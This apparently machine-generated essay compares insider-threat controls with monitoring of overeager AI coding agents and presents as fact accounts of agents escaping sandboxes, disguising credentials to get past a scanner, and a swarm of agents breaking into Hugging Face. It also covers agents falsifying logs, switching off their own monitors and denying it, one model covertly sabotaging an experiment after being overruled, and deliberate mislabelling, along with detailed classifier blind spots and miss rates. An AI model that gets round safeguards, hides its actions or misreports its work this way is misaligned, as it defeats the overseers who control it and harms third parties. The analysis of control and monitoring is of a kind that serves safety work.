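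| Changed the computing environment unnecessarily | 9.8% | 11.0% | 28.0% |
| Used excessive computing resources | 0% | 1.5% | 19.0% |

A manager who looked only at the top row would have no complaints. Many of the unrequested files were probably test scripts, which clutter a project but do little harm. The unrequested deletions are more serious, though some were honest mistakes rather than overeagerness, in which agents in the benchmark removed the wrong file after failing to check what depended on it.

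Changes to a function's signature, which other code relies on to call it, stayed below 5% almost everywhere across all the agents. Unwanted changes to a function's written description, which don't affect whether the program runs, reached 59% for one combination of agent and model.

Neither benchmark tested an insider-threat control, so they can't show how many of these violations such a control would miss. The results from Qu and colleagues offer some support for judging actions and ignoring motives, because their scoring program found 1,951 violations without any signs of hostility to rely on. But they had set the traps themselves and listed in advance what counted as overreach, which companies seldom do for ordinary work.

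### Reading the log instead

Companies look for grievances and odd hours partly because they can't see what employees think and can see only some of what they do. Greitzer and colleagues note that US employers may need consent to monitor electronic communications and that disability law may restrict psychological testing. These limits don't apply to agents. A company can record every command an agent issues, and often the agent's written explanation for it, so it may matter much less that the usual signs are missing.

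This view has some merit. DeepSeek V4 Pro noted the risk in writing just before it switched accounts, which few human insiders do. OpenAI's monitor, which relies largely on written reasoning, also flagged the agent in the data-pipeline case.

However, a complete log is not enough by itself, because somebody has to read and understand it. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, three people labelled each of 200 agent runs, and the researchers compared the majority view with the judgements of AI models. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the people 92.5% of the time on whether the agent had changed its environment unnecessarily, but only 72% of the time on whether it had done what the instructions required. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the need to follow every action through a long log. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with the people only 48% of the time on whether the agent had used excessive resources, no better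 than tossing a coin. Newer models would probably do better.

Logs can also be incomplete. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their records could miss network activity and changes inside a browser or code editor.

The agent's stated reasons can also make a monitor less accurate. When Anthropic tried giving its classifier the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Anthropic removes both because it thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to present its decision favourably. An agent can cause this problem without lying. It may write in good faith that the user has already approved a deletion, and a monitor looking for hostility will find none in that sentence.

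Anthropic still considers monitoring a model's written reasoning a useful complement, because it may reveal a harmful intention behind harmless-looking actions. That helps mainly with scheming agents. The useful passages in an overeager agent's reasoning are those where it notices a limit and carries on, and a monitor told to look for hostile plans could easily miss them. A company can change the monitor's instructions without building a new control. That would not help when an agent never notices the limit, because its reasoning would look the same as that of an agent doing authorised work.

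## The view that persistent agents end up behaving like adversaries

An agent that spends an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox has almost certainly noticed the restriction, since it keeps trying new ways past it after earlier ones fail. It may only be trying to finish the user's task. But if it treats each control as an obstacle to that task, it will end up doing many of the things an intruder does, and controls built for intruders ought to catch it.

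Persistence makes an agent more likely to get past a barrier, but also more likely to set off an alarm. Suppose a barrier stops 99% of attempts. An agent that gives up after one failure almost never gets through, but one that makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of getting through at least once, or about 63%. Now suppose an alarm detects just 5% of attempts. Each attempt has a 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 chance of getting through, setting off the alarm or both, which is 5.95%. If the agent keeps trying until one of these happens, the chance that the alarm goes off no later than the breakthrough is 5/5.95, or about 84%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent learns from its failures, and an alarm only helps if someone acts on it.

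### An agent that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. It had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, but this one often looked for a way around those limits.

In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a real improvement and had instructions to post results only on Slack, but the contest's rules ask entrants to submit publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness, got out and submitted its entry. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already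 seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

The agent could have made an honest mistake in choosing between two sets of instructions. Breaking out of the sandbox is harder to excuse, and a security team would call the result a leak of company research.

In another case, the model found that other systems had solved its problem but their solutions were private, so it tried to get them from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access token, so the model disguised the token and the scanner no longer recognised it. The model told the user what it was doing and why, which a scheming model would be unlikely to do.

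Many controls check one action at a time. They block forbidden actions, ask the user to approve sensitive ones and let the rest through. OpenAI argues that this fails over hours or days of work, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The scanner case only partly supports this argument, because a reviewer who read the disguised token together with the agent's comment on it would hardly have needed the rest of the trajectory.

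OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. Some of the apparent defiance may therefore have happened because the model forgot its instructions. A new monitor checks the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm is false.

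To test these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The improvement is hard to measure because OpenAI gives no figures and the model did not always repeat its original behaviour.

Three of the misses illustrate what counted as low severity. In one, the model started a second agent with its permission checks off, though it could have done the job with them on. In another, it searched for a missing resource on its owner's other machines and tried and failed to get into colleagues' machines too. In the third, it issued a command to stop every process it could, but the command timed out. The last two were minor partly because, by luck, the attempts failed. Lim and Neo disregard outcomes when they judge overreach, so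 they would presumably have judged these two more harshly.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day its investigators linked other OpenAI agents to a break-in at another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

During ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Each task in the test gives an agent a program with a specified weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it intended the agents to work separately, without internet access.

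Many of the tasks were impossible. Greenblatt, of the safety research group Redwood Research, and two METR researchers investigated the incident over six days at OpenAI. Their report cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the incident.

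According to OpenAI's technical report, the first message board had appeared in May, during training, after agents ran into other tasks they could not complete. They left notes for each other on a shared server that supplied software packages.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server | No recorded response |
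| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for each other | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and the internet |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the server | A security alert led staff to ExploitGym and the message board, but they advised that the run need not stop |
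| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the server unavailable | Responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Agents built a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Agents found exposed Hugging Face credentials and broke into its systems | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert about unusual account activity started an investigation, which found the Hugging Face link the next day |

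Staff who handled the June alert knew about the message board, but the leaders of the July response did not. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Greenblatt and the METR researchers say about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

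The agents didn't need to attack Hugging Face to pass the test. Greenblatt recounts that within four hours they had found a general way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to fool the one they expected. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

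An AI model classified the reasons for joining given by 100 agents that arrived at the busiest time, allowing more than one reason per agent. It counted 97 that sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 that sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 that sought shared infrastructure or credentials, and only 21 that expressed a wish to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

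The instructions limited the agents to the specified weakness, and the agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access because it considered this manipulation of a real person. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

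By this point, some agents fit the definition of an overeager agent less well, because they were no longer pursuing the goal they had been given. They risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, for example by trying to crash the program they needed. One agent hesitated to attack real infrastructure, then carried on when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work together. These agents had drifted from the user's task, but as far as anyone can tell, they did not start with a secret plan.

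### False records and readable reasoning

Greenblatt and the METR researchers examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found false records of what an agent had run in at least 96 of them. All the false records they found were small, obvious tests of this kind of falsification. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and some tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries, apparently without success.

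When agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer. They often wrote about getting past automated security checks but rarely about deceiving people. The clearest exceptions, such as a malicious code submission with a harmless-sounding description, were aimed at Hugging Face.

The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). They didn't catch Sol lying but could not rule out that it had, and a successful forgery might have left no trace in the transcript.

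A falsified log is unreliable even if the agent only wanted to impress a scorer, so the motive is little comfort to a security team. METR's earlier judgement that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents in its catalogue depended on the logs surviving. The team might be glad, however, that the agents discussed the forgeries openly in their reasoning, which a scheming agent would have good reason to avoid.

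### The monitors that were not running

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of agents in many of its training runs and in most of its internal coding work. It did not run those monitors on the evaluations that led to the attack, and it also left out the instructions, safety classifiers and automatic review that it uses with customers. The automatic review flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later ran it on transcripts from the incident.

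OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitor it had in August would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate what the monitors it had in July could have caught. OpenAI's investigators had used hindsight to improve detection of this kind of behaviour, and the company does not say how much of that improvement went into the monitor used for the estimate. It also gives no false-alarm rate. In a test where hacking is the assignment, a monitor has to distinguish permitted hacking from unauthorised hacking, and if it had sent staff hundreds of false alerts, they might not have gained the extra day to respond.

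An alert also doesn't stop anything unless someone acts on it. In June, staff traced an alert to the right evaluation and message board but let the run continue. OpenAI now expects people who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied to the June alert, the run might have ended two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

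Speed matters because in under 13 hours the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, guidance for developers who build on its models, warns that an action may finish before the monitor raises a concern, and that stopping the agent will not undo the action.

Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the AI analysis of the transcripts was "often missing key details", and presents this as a reason to doubt how well reasoning monitors understand what they read. The inference goes a bit far, because explaining what a thousand agents did is much harder than flagging a single agent that writes that it is attacking a third party.

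Sol made a more worrying mistake when Greenblatt and the METR researchers asked it to review the malicious code submission. It failed to make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. A second review suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the concern, because the agent had approval from the message board. But that approval came from other agents taking part in the attack. Anthropic withholds agents' messages from its classifier partly to avoid this kind of persuasion.

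Ordinary security tools did better in one respect, because they raised alerts without anyone needing to know the agents' goals. Scanning inside the network set off the alert on 27 June, and unusual account activity set off the one on 19 July. This is good evidence that persistent agents can trip controls meant for intruders. However, the second alert came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and it concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems.

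### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

OpenAI disclosed two more cases in October 2026, this time from routine coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. Earlier, while searching old Slack messages, it had been told not to send any, and it took this as a reason to turn off the alerts. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program removed its monitor so that the program would match a reference version, then told the user that it had not done so.

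Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off, and had not determined whether the two agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring.

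Persistence seems an odd explanation, because the monitor wasn't stopping the agent from finishing in either account. Both agents applied an ordinary instruction to something it was never meant to cover. The false denial in the second case is more troubling, and an investigator would want to know whether the agent was hiding the removal or reporting carelessly. Still, the program had no monitor in either case until somebody found out, and a control that an agent can switch off during normal work is a poor defence against any kind of agent.

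A study of 8,600 real coding sessions gives a rough estimate of how often agents weaken checks on their work. The researchers drew on a public collection called SWE-chat and on their own agents' traffic. They defined "monitor evasion" as any weakening of monitoring or review without the user's permission, even if the agent admitted it. In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case, meaning one that was blatant or had serious consequences. In one case, an agent removed the rule requiring approval for changes to a project's main version, added its own work and then restored the rule.

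An AI judge did the scoring, and a second model challenged every severe rating before the researchers reviewed the disagreements. The agents often described skipping a check as "pragmatic" or expedient, especially for a small change, which sounds more like an impatient employee than a spy. The figure can't serve as a rate of scheming, because the definition includes shortcuts that the agents took openly.

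OpenAI may be able to measure this more directly. ABC News reports that the company is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring for misaligned behaviour. To be useful here, the tests would have to distinguish an agent that acts to avoid scrutiny from one that drops a monitor while copying a reference version.

### Whether the aim still matters

None of this shows an agent with a hidden long-term aim. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote at length about passing a test, and falsified records that they expected a scorer to read. Their behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A simpler explanation than scheming is that the agents were stuck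 on impossible tasks with few reminders of what was off limits, although a scheming model might also behave better in the ChatGPT setting to avoid suspicion.

The agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Greenblatt and the METR researchers could report only what the agents wrote and did in one week of July, which does not show that the model had no other aims.

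A defender who judges only actions would say the agent's aim makes no difference, since Hugging Face had to replace its stolen credentials whatever the aim was. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praises OpenAI for pausing its long-running model and publishing the details, but calls getting round restrictions to complete a task "the most classic alignment failure of all". Zvi connects it to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as access and resources. If that is right, a company that guards its credentials well doesn't need to know an agent's goal.

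This answer is convincing for blocking an attack in progress, but less so for predicting which attacks a company will notice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face posted tens of thousands of messages, passed commands and results through a public dataset on the site they were attacking, and explained themselves in writing as they went. A scheming agent would presumably avoid all three. OpenAI's estimate of more than a day's warning therefore applies to agents that made little effort to hide from people, and a company can't assume it would get as much warning of a scheming agent. On this evidence, controls built for malice may catch persistent overeager agents more easily than malicious ones.

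The aim behind an attack also affects how to prevent the next one. OpenAI now trains its agents to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible. That should help a good deal if the behaviour came from being unable to finish the task, but very little if the task was only a pretext for another aim.

Many overeager agents never become persistent, because nothing blocks them. The Anthropic agent that tried to delete shared branches had the access it needed and thought it was doing what the user had asked. It met no barrier it had to get around and made no failed attempt that could have set off an alarm, so it had no reason to behave like an intruder.

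## The view that clear limits work better than policing

The Anthropic agent that tried to delete shared branches might not have done so if the request had said to delete only the copies on the user's own machine. An agent that wanted to help would then have had no reason to touch the server. On this view, a company should first tell its agents what they may do and train them to respect those limits, then use monitors to catch any remaining violations.

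The view also implies that scheming agents learn nothing new from a rule, because they already know their users would object to what they're doing. If clear limits stop overeager agents but not scheming ones, a company could use a rule as a test and treat any agent that still breaks it as suspected of scheming.

### Removing the statement of scope

While building Overeager-Gen, the benchmark in *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu and colleagues measured how much a stated limit matters. They started with 101 expert-designed scenarios covering 24 kinds of overreach. A program made five variants of each by changing the wording of the request, the files, the number of distractions, the traps and how openly the scenario stated its limits. A trap is a forbidden action that a program can detect, such as deleting a particular file.

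The benchmark would be useless if careful and reckless agents got the same score, so three scripts acted out a cautious, a moderate and an overeager agent in each variant. If T is the set of traps a script triggered, the variant had to satisfy:

T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(overeager), with T(cautious) ≠ T(overeager)

In one cleanup task, the cautious script deleted only temporary files and triggered no traps. The moderate one also deleted an old database file, which triggered one, and the overeager one deleted two whole folders, which triggered two. The task also had to be possible to finish without triggering any. Of 505 candidates, 500 passed, and the other five were duplicates. The behavioural check therefore rejected none of them, so it is hard to know how demanding it was.

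Qu and colleagues ran these 500 scenarios on 15 combinations of four coding agents and six models, with permission prompts switched off. A program checked the recorded actions and the files, and counted a run as overeager if it triggered at least one trap. The average rate was 10.8%, ranging from 0.2% for OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.7 to 27.7% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. They credit OpenHands's low rates to its habit of asking before it continues. That habit can't be very dependable, because OpenHands with another model had the highest rate in their later SNARE benchmark.

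Two people then checked 50 runs, 25 of which the program had flagged. They upheld 19 of the flags and found no misses. But they could see the program's verdict and only the first 200 characters of the request, which limited their ability to find anything the program had missed.

For the test of stated limits, the researchers used a separate set of 76 scenarios, each in two versions. One version included a block headed "Scope of consent", which stated what the user had authorised, and the other left it out. Everything else was identical. These are the overeager rates for Claude Code:

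| Model | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

With GLM-4.6, removing the statement changed the result in 13 scenarios, always for the worse. If the statement made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 13 going the same way would be 2 × 0.5¹³, or about 0.00024.

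The effect nearly vanished in the larger set, where Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated limit and 11.8% of those with an explicit one, a gap that could easily be chance. Qu and colleagues say the effect was diluted because the program was varying four other features at the same time. That can't be the whole explanation, because averaging over other features would not shrink an effect that was the same everywhere. A statement of scope probably helps a lot in some situations and very little in others, and the 76 hand-picked scenarios contained more of the first kind. Results on the smaller set were also unstable. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7 overreached in 21.1% of scenarios in one generated version and 6.6% in another. A company that adds such a statement to its prompts can reasonably expect some benefit, but it shouldn't count on a 17-point reduction.

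### Matching a sentence or understanding a limit

Qu and colleagues think that an agent given a statement of scope stops working out the limits for itself and only checks its actions against the statement. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, interprets the result the same way. If this interpretation is right, the agent's safety depends on how complete the statement is.

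The experiment doesn't establish this, though. A new employee would also make fewer mistakes with a written list of what to delete, and that wouldn't show that the employee couldn't think. Researchers could separate the two explanations by forbidding one action and checking whether the agent also avoids a similar one that the rule doesn't mention.

Some evidence suggests that agents read limits too literally. On some tasks in *Door's Locked, Try the Window*, a ban on editing read-only files did not stop two of three coding agents, but an instruction to stop and report the problem did. An agent that understood the purpose of the ban probably would not have needed the second instruction. Agents can also violate the literal wording of a limit. In one Overeager-Gen scenario with explicit limits, OpenHands with GLM-4.6 deleted a file marked "do not delete".

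A company may not care how a rule works as long as it works. The problem is limits that nobody thought to write down. The OpenAI agent that turned off security alerts did so because someone had told it not to send Slack messages, and few users would have thought to add that the alerts should stay on.

### A written ban in realistic sessions

A model may also behave better when it suspects a test, and Lim and Neo designed their continuation audits to avoid this problem. The 100 real sessions came from 41 public software projects. An AI model chose a natural place to cut each session, the simulation continued from there for up to three exchanges, and judges scored only what the agent did after the cut.

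An AI judge found the continuations about as realistic as the sessions they came from. When comparing transcripts with other real sessions, it picked the continuations as more realistic 42% of the time, the original sessions 43% of the time, and audits invented from scratch 29% of the time. Agents wondered whether they were being tested in only 5 of the 900 audits.

There were three scenarios, which Lim and Neo ran 100 times on each of three models:

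- The system rejected the agent's login while a colleague's valid login sat in a nearby file. Agents used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 sessions, with DeepSeek V4 Pro the worst.
- The user asked only questions and never requested a change. Agents edited files anyway in 6 to 31 sessions. Kimi K3 did so in 31, about twice as often as DeepSeek, the next highest.
- The agent needed to edit a locked file. This was where agents overstepped about nine times in ten, with GPT-5.6 Terra the worst.

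The first range is probably too low, because in some sessions the agent never came across the colleague's login. The second may be too high, because perhaps nearly half of the flagged sessions involved only comments or documentation. About seven in ten audits got the lowest score on a general 1-to-10 scale of overeagerness, so most of this behaviour was mild.

The best evidence for this view is the locked-file scenario, where a written rule of a few lines was enough to stop Terra and DeepSeek. A lock alone could be deliberate or just a fault, and the rule removed that doubt. Zero cases in 100 sessions is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, but even a monitor that removed nine-tenths of a problem with no false alarms would be remarkable.

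Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. In one, it acknowledged the rule as "a hard constraint from the project" and then reasoned that it needed to work around it. In another, it tried to unlock the file by reflex, reread the rule, and put its change in a file it was allowed to edit, which looks more like a bad habit than defiance. Kimi's average score on the general scale rose from 1.78 to 1.89, while the other two models' scores fell by about half a point. The rule prevented most of the lock-breaking, but by the judge's scores it did not improve Kimi's overall conduct.

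Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post for the model, warns of "excessive proactiveness". Moonshot attributes this to training on long, difficult tasks, and advises developers who need firm boundaries to state them explicitly in the agent's instructions. Lim and Neo's result suggests that developers should follow this advice but not rely on it alone.

Kimi's results also show why a rule makes a poor test for scheming. Suppose that 1 model in 100 is scheming, that scheming models break an explicit rule half the time, and that overeager ones break it 13% of the time. Seeing a model break the rule then raises the chance that it is scheming from 1% to only about 4%, and seeing it obey lowers the chance to about 0.6%. Half the time is a generous guess, since a scheming model would have good reason to obey whenever it thought somebody was checking.

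### One rules file, four agents

Developers often put standing instructions in a file that the agent reads at the start of each job. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested one such 278-word file on Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The agents worked on small software projects with the rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or no file.

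Three of the agents also faced four temptations: a way around a refused request, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send away an access token, and a recommendation to install an invented software package. The rules file for these tests included an extra rule about the boundary being tested. For comparison, Dhuri built a simple filter, called a gate, that blocked forbidden requests regardless of what the agent had read.

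A mistake spoiled the main comparison. In three of the four tests, the agents with no file and those with the rules file always ran behind the gate, so nobody knows how often they would have got through without it. Dhuri could count only attempts to cross, which agents made in 3 of 45 runs without the file and 2 of 45 with it. All five runs used OpenCode, and the gate blocked every attempt.

One smaller result favours the rules file. OpenCode used an access token it had found in all five runs with no file and in four of five with the neutral file. When the rules file prohibited using credentials it had not been given for the task, the token never reached the service, though the gate had to block one attempt. Five runs are very few, but the neutral-file result makes it less likely that simply having a file made the difference.

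The rules also did some harm. One required any operation that might run twice, such as a payment, to check for a unique key so that repeating it would have no effect. Another required the agent to implement exactly what the task specified. Codex CLI applied the first rule to operations the task had not named, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores barely changed. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex CLI passed the tests it wrote itself and reported that the task was complete, but failed more than half of the hidden tests.

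Here a rule meant to restrict an agent caused it to add something nobody had asked for. Dhuri accepts that Codex CLI's reading was defensible, because the file also included an instruction to choose the strictest interpretation when in doubt. A better-written rule might have avoided the problem, but the rule's author would have seen no sign of it when using three of the four agents.

It is also hard to check whether agents follow these files. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of how well coding agents follow such instructions, notes that it can measure only the rules that a script can test. If those rules are mostly about formatting and naming, a high score would be weak evidence of security.

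### Models that knew and went ahead

Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment study put models from several companies in simulated workplaces where they could protect themselves or their goals by doing harm. Some blackmailed a person who was about to shut them down, or leaked company secrets, while acknowledging that this was wrong. Direct instructions not to do these things made them less common but did not stop them.

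Newer models do much better on the original scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail and espionage cases and got mostly refusals, apart from some blackmail responses that ran out of space. But those scenarios had been public for a year, and the paper calls for harder, less public ones.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment on a model. The project lead tells it that the decision is final and restricts its right to post objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would probably restart it, so it had to "intervene subtly". Most of the other models also interfered in some runs, but they nearly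 always told the team. The firm refusal seems to have given Gemini a reason to act secretly.

This result comes from a single scenario, which the researchers developed partly by trying it on Gemini. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the scenario might be a test. Still, the result is roughly what the view predicts for an agent with its own aim.

Another of their experiments fits the view less well. They asked AI models to label whether another model had obeyed its operator. That other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the right label was always "non-compliant", but they told the labeling models that this label would help train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. The rate of wrong labels fell to 16.7% when they told it instead that the "compliant" label would have that effect, so the model was evidently choosing labels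 for their consequences.

Lynch and colleagues then replaced the loose definition of compliance with a strict one, and Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 6.7%. In most of the other cases it returned no valid label, usually because it openly declined, which Anthropic's guidelines allow. The other Claude models still gave wrong labels in 6.7% to 23.3% of cases.

A clear rule cut deliberate mislabelling by about nine-tenths, slightly more than the ban on unlocking files cut Kimi K3's violations. The rule may have done this partly by clearing up real confusion about the word "compliant". But if an explicit rule works about as well on a model that is knowingly working against its instructions as on one that is too eager to help, a company can't tell from the rule's effect which kind it has.

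### Training, deterrence and a way to stop

What a model learned in training can outweigh a rule in its prompt. Anthropic found that most of its safety training for Claude 4 used ordinary conversations without tools, and it now thinks the shortage of training with tools largely explains the blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe several attempts to close this gap.

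The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests. This lowered the rate of harmful choices only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, lowered the rate as much and also improved behaviour in unrelated tests.

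This is encouraging for training in restraint, but the tests involved blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes. Blackmail is clearly outside a model's mandate, whereas overeager agents often go wrong because the mandate is unclear. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training too close to the test can lower the measured rate without making the model much safer elsewhere.

Companies have long tried the same remedies on people, with mixed results. They write policies, train staff to follow them and threaten to dismiss anyone who doesn't. The insiders CISA classes as negligent generally know the policy already, and employees surveyed by Guo and colleagues gave practical advantage as one reason for breaking rules. Threats don't stop everyone either. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares models that lie to their overseers with human insiders who hid their actions for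 decades even though they knew the penalties.

Some insider-threat researchers therefore also recommend positive deterrence, which means treating and supporting employees well enough that they want to protect the organisation. Much of this aims to prevent grievances, which an overeager agent doesn't have. But support also includes letting people admit that they can't do something. An employee who can safely say they will miss a deadline has less reason to borrow a colleague's password to meet it.

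Agents may also need a permitted way to stop when they can't finish a task. In *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, models given an impossible programming task often cheated even when the prompt forbade it, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest to avoid failing. A ban rules out cheating but still leaves the agent with a task it can't finish. That may be why the instruction to stop and report worked when a ban on editing had not. When Lynch and colleagues gave their labelling models a formal option to decline, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 4.4% even under the loose definition, although Sonnet 4.6 still gave them in 26.7% of cases.

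Users can undo some of this by pressing for results. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues found that coding agents began exploiting a test sooner when users pressed them harder to raise their score, and that instructions not to do so reduced the behavior. A company that gives its agents a careful rules file might also look at what its staff type after an agent's first failed attempt.

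## Whether monitors can tell authorised from unauthorised actions

A company that has told its agents what they may do still needs to catch any that do something else. A monitor that blocks actions in advance has to determine whether each action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. With theft, knowing that the action is dangerous is usually enough. Hardly any user wants an agent to send the company's passwords to an unknown website, so a monitor that recognises the transfer can block it with little need to check for permission.

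Users ask for many other dangerous actions. For example, a programmer may tell an agent to force-push, which replaces a project's shared history with the agent's version. An agent that force-pushes without being asked can wipe out a colleague's work. A monitor that detects the force-push must still determine whether the user wanted it, and if it wrongly concludes that the user did, it lets the overeager agent through.

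### How Anthropic's classifier decides

Anthropic's permission classifier is part of auto mode, a Claude Code setting that replaces the prompts for a user to approve each action. Anthropic described it in March 2026.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without review, because reading and searching change nothing. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the launch of helper agents.

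The classifier gets only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Leaving out the commands' results protects it from instructions that an attacker may have planted there. But if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. A monitor that read the whole trajectory could check this.

Anthropic also tested a version without the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for, because it had no evidence of what they wanted.

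The classifier then works in two stages. First, an AI model instructed to lean towards blocking gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action. If the answer is no, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final. It checks the action against more than twenty rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a fix.

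When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and escalates to the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

A helper agent receives its instructions from the main agent in the place where a user's request would normally appear, so whatever the main agent tells it to do looks authorised. Claude Code therefore also runs the classifier when the main agent hands over the work, because at that point the classifier can still compare the instructions with what the user said.

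### What it missed

Anthropic tested the classifier itself, on three sets of actions.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

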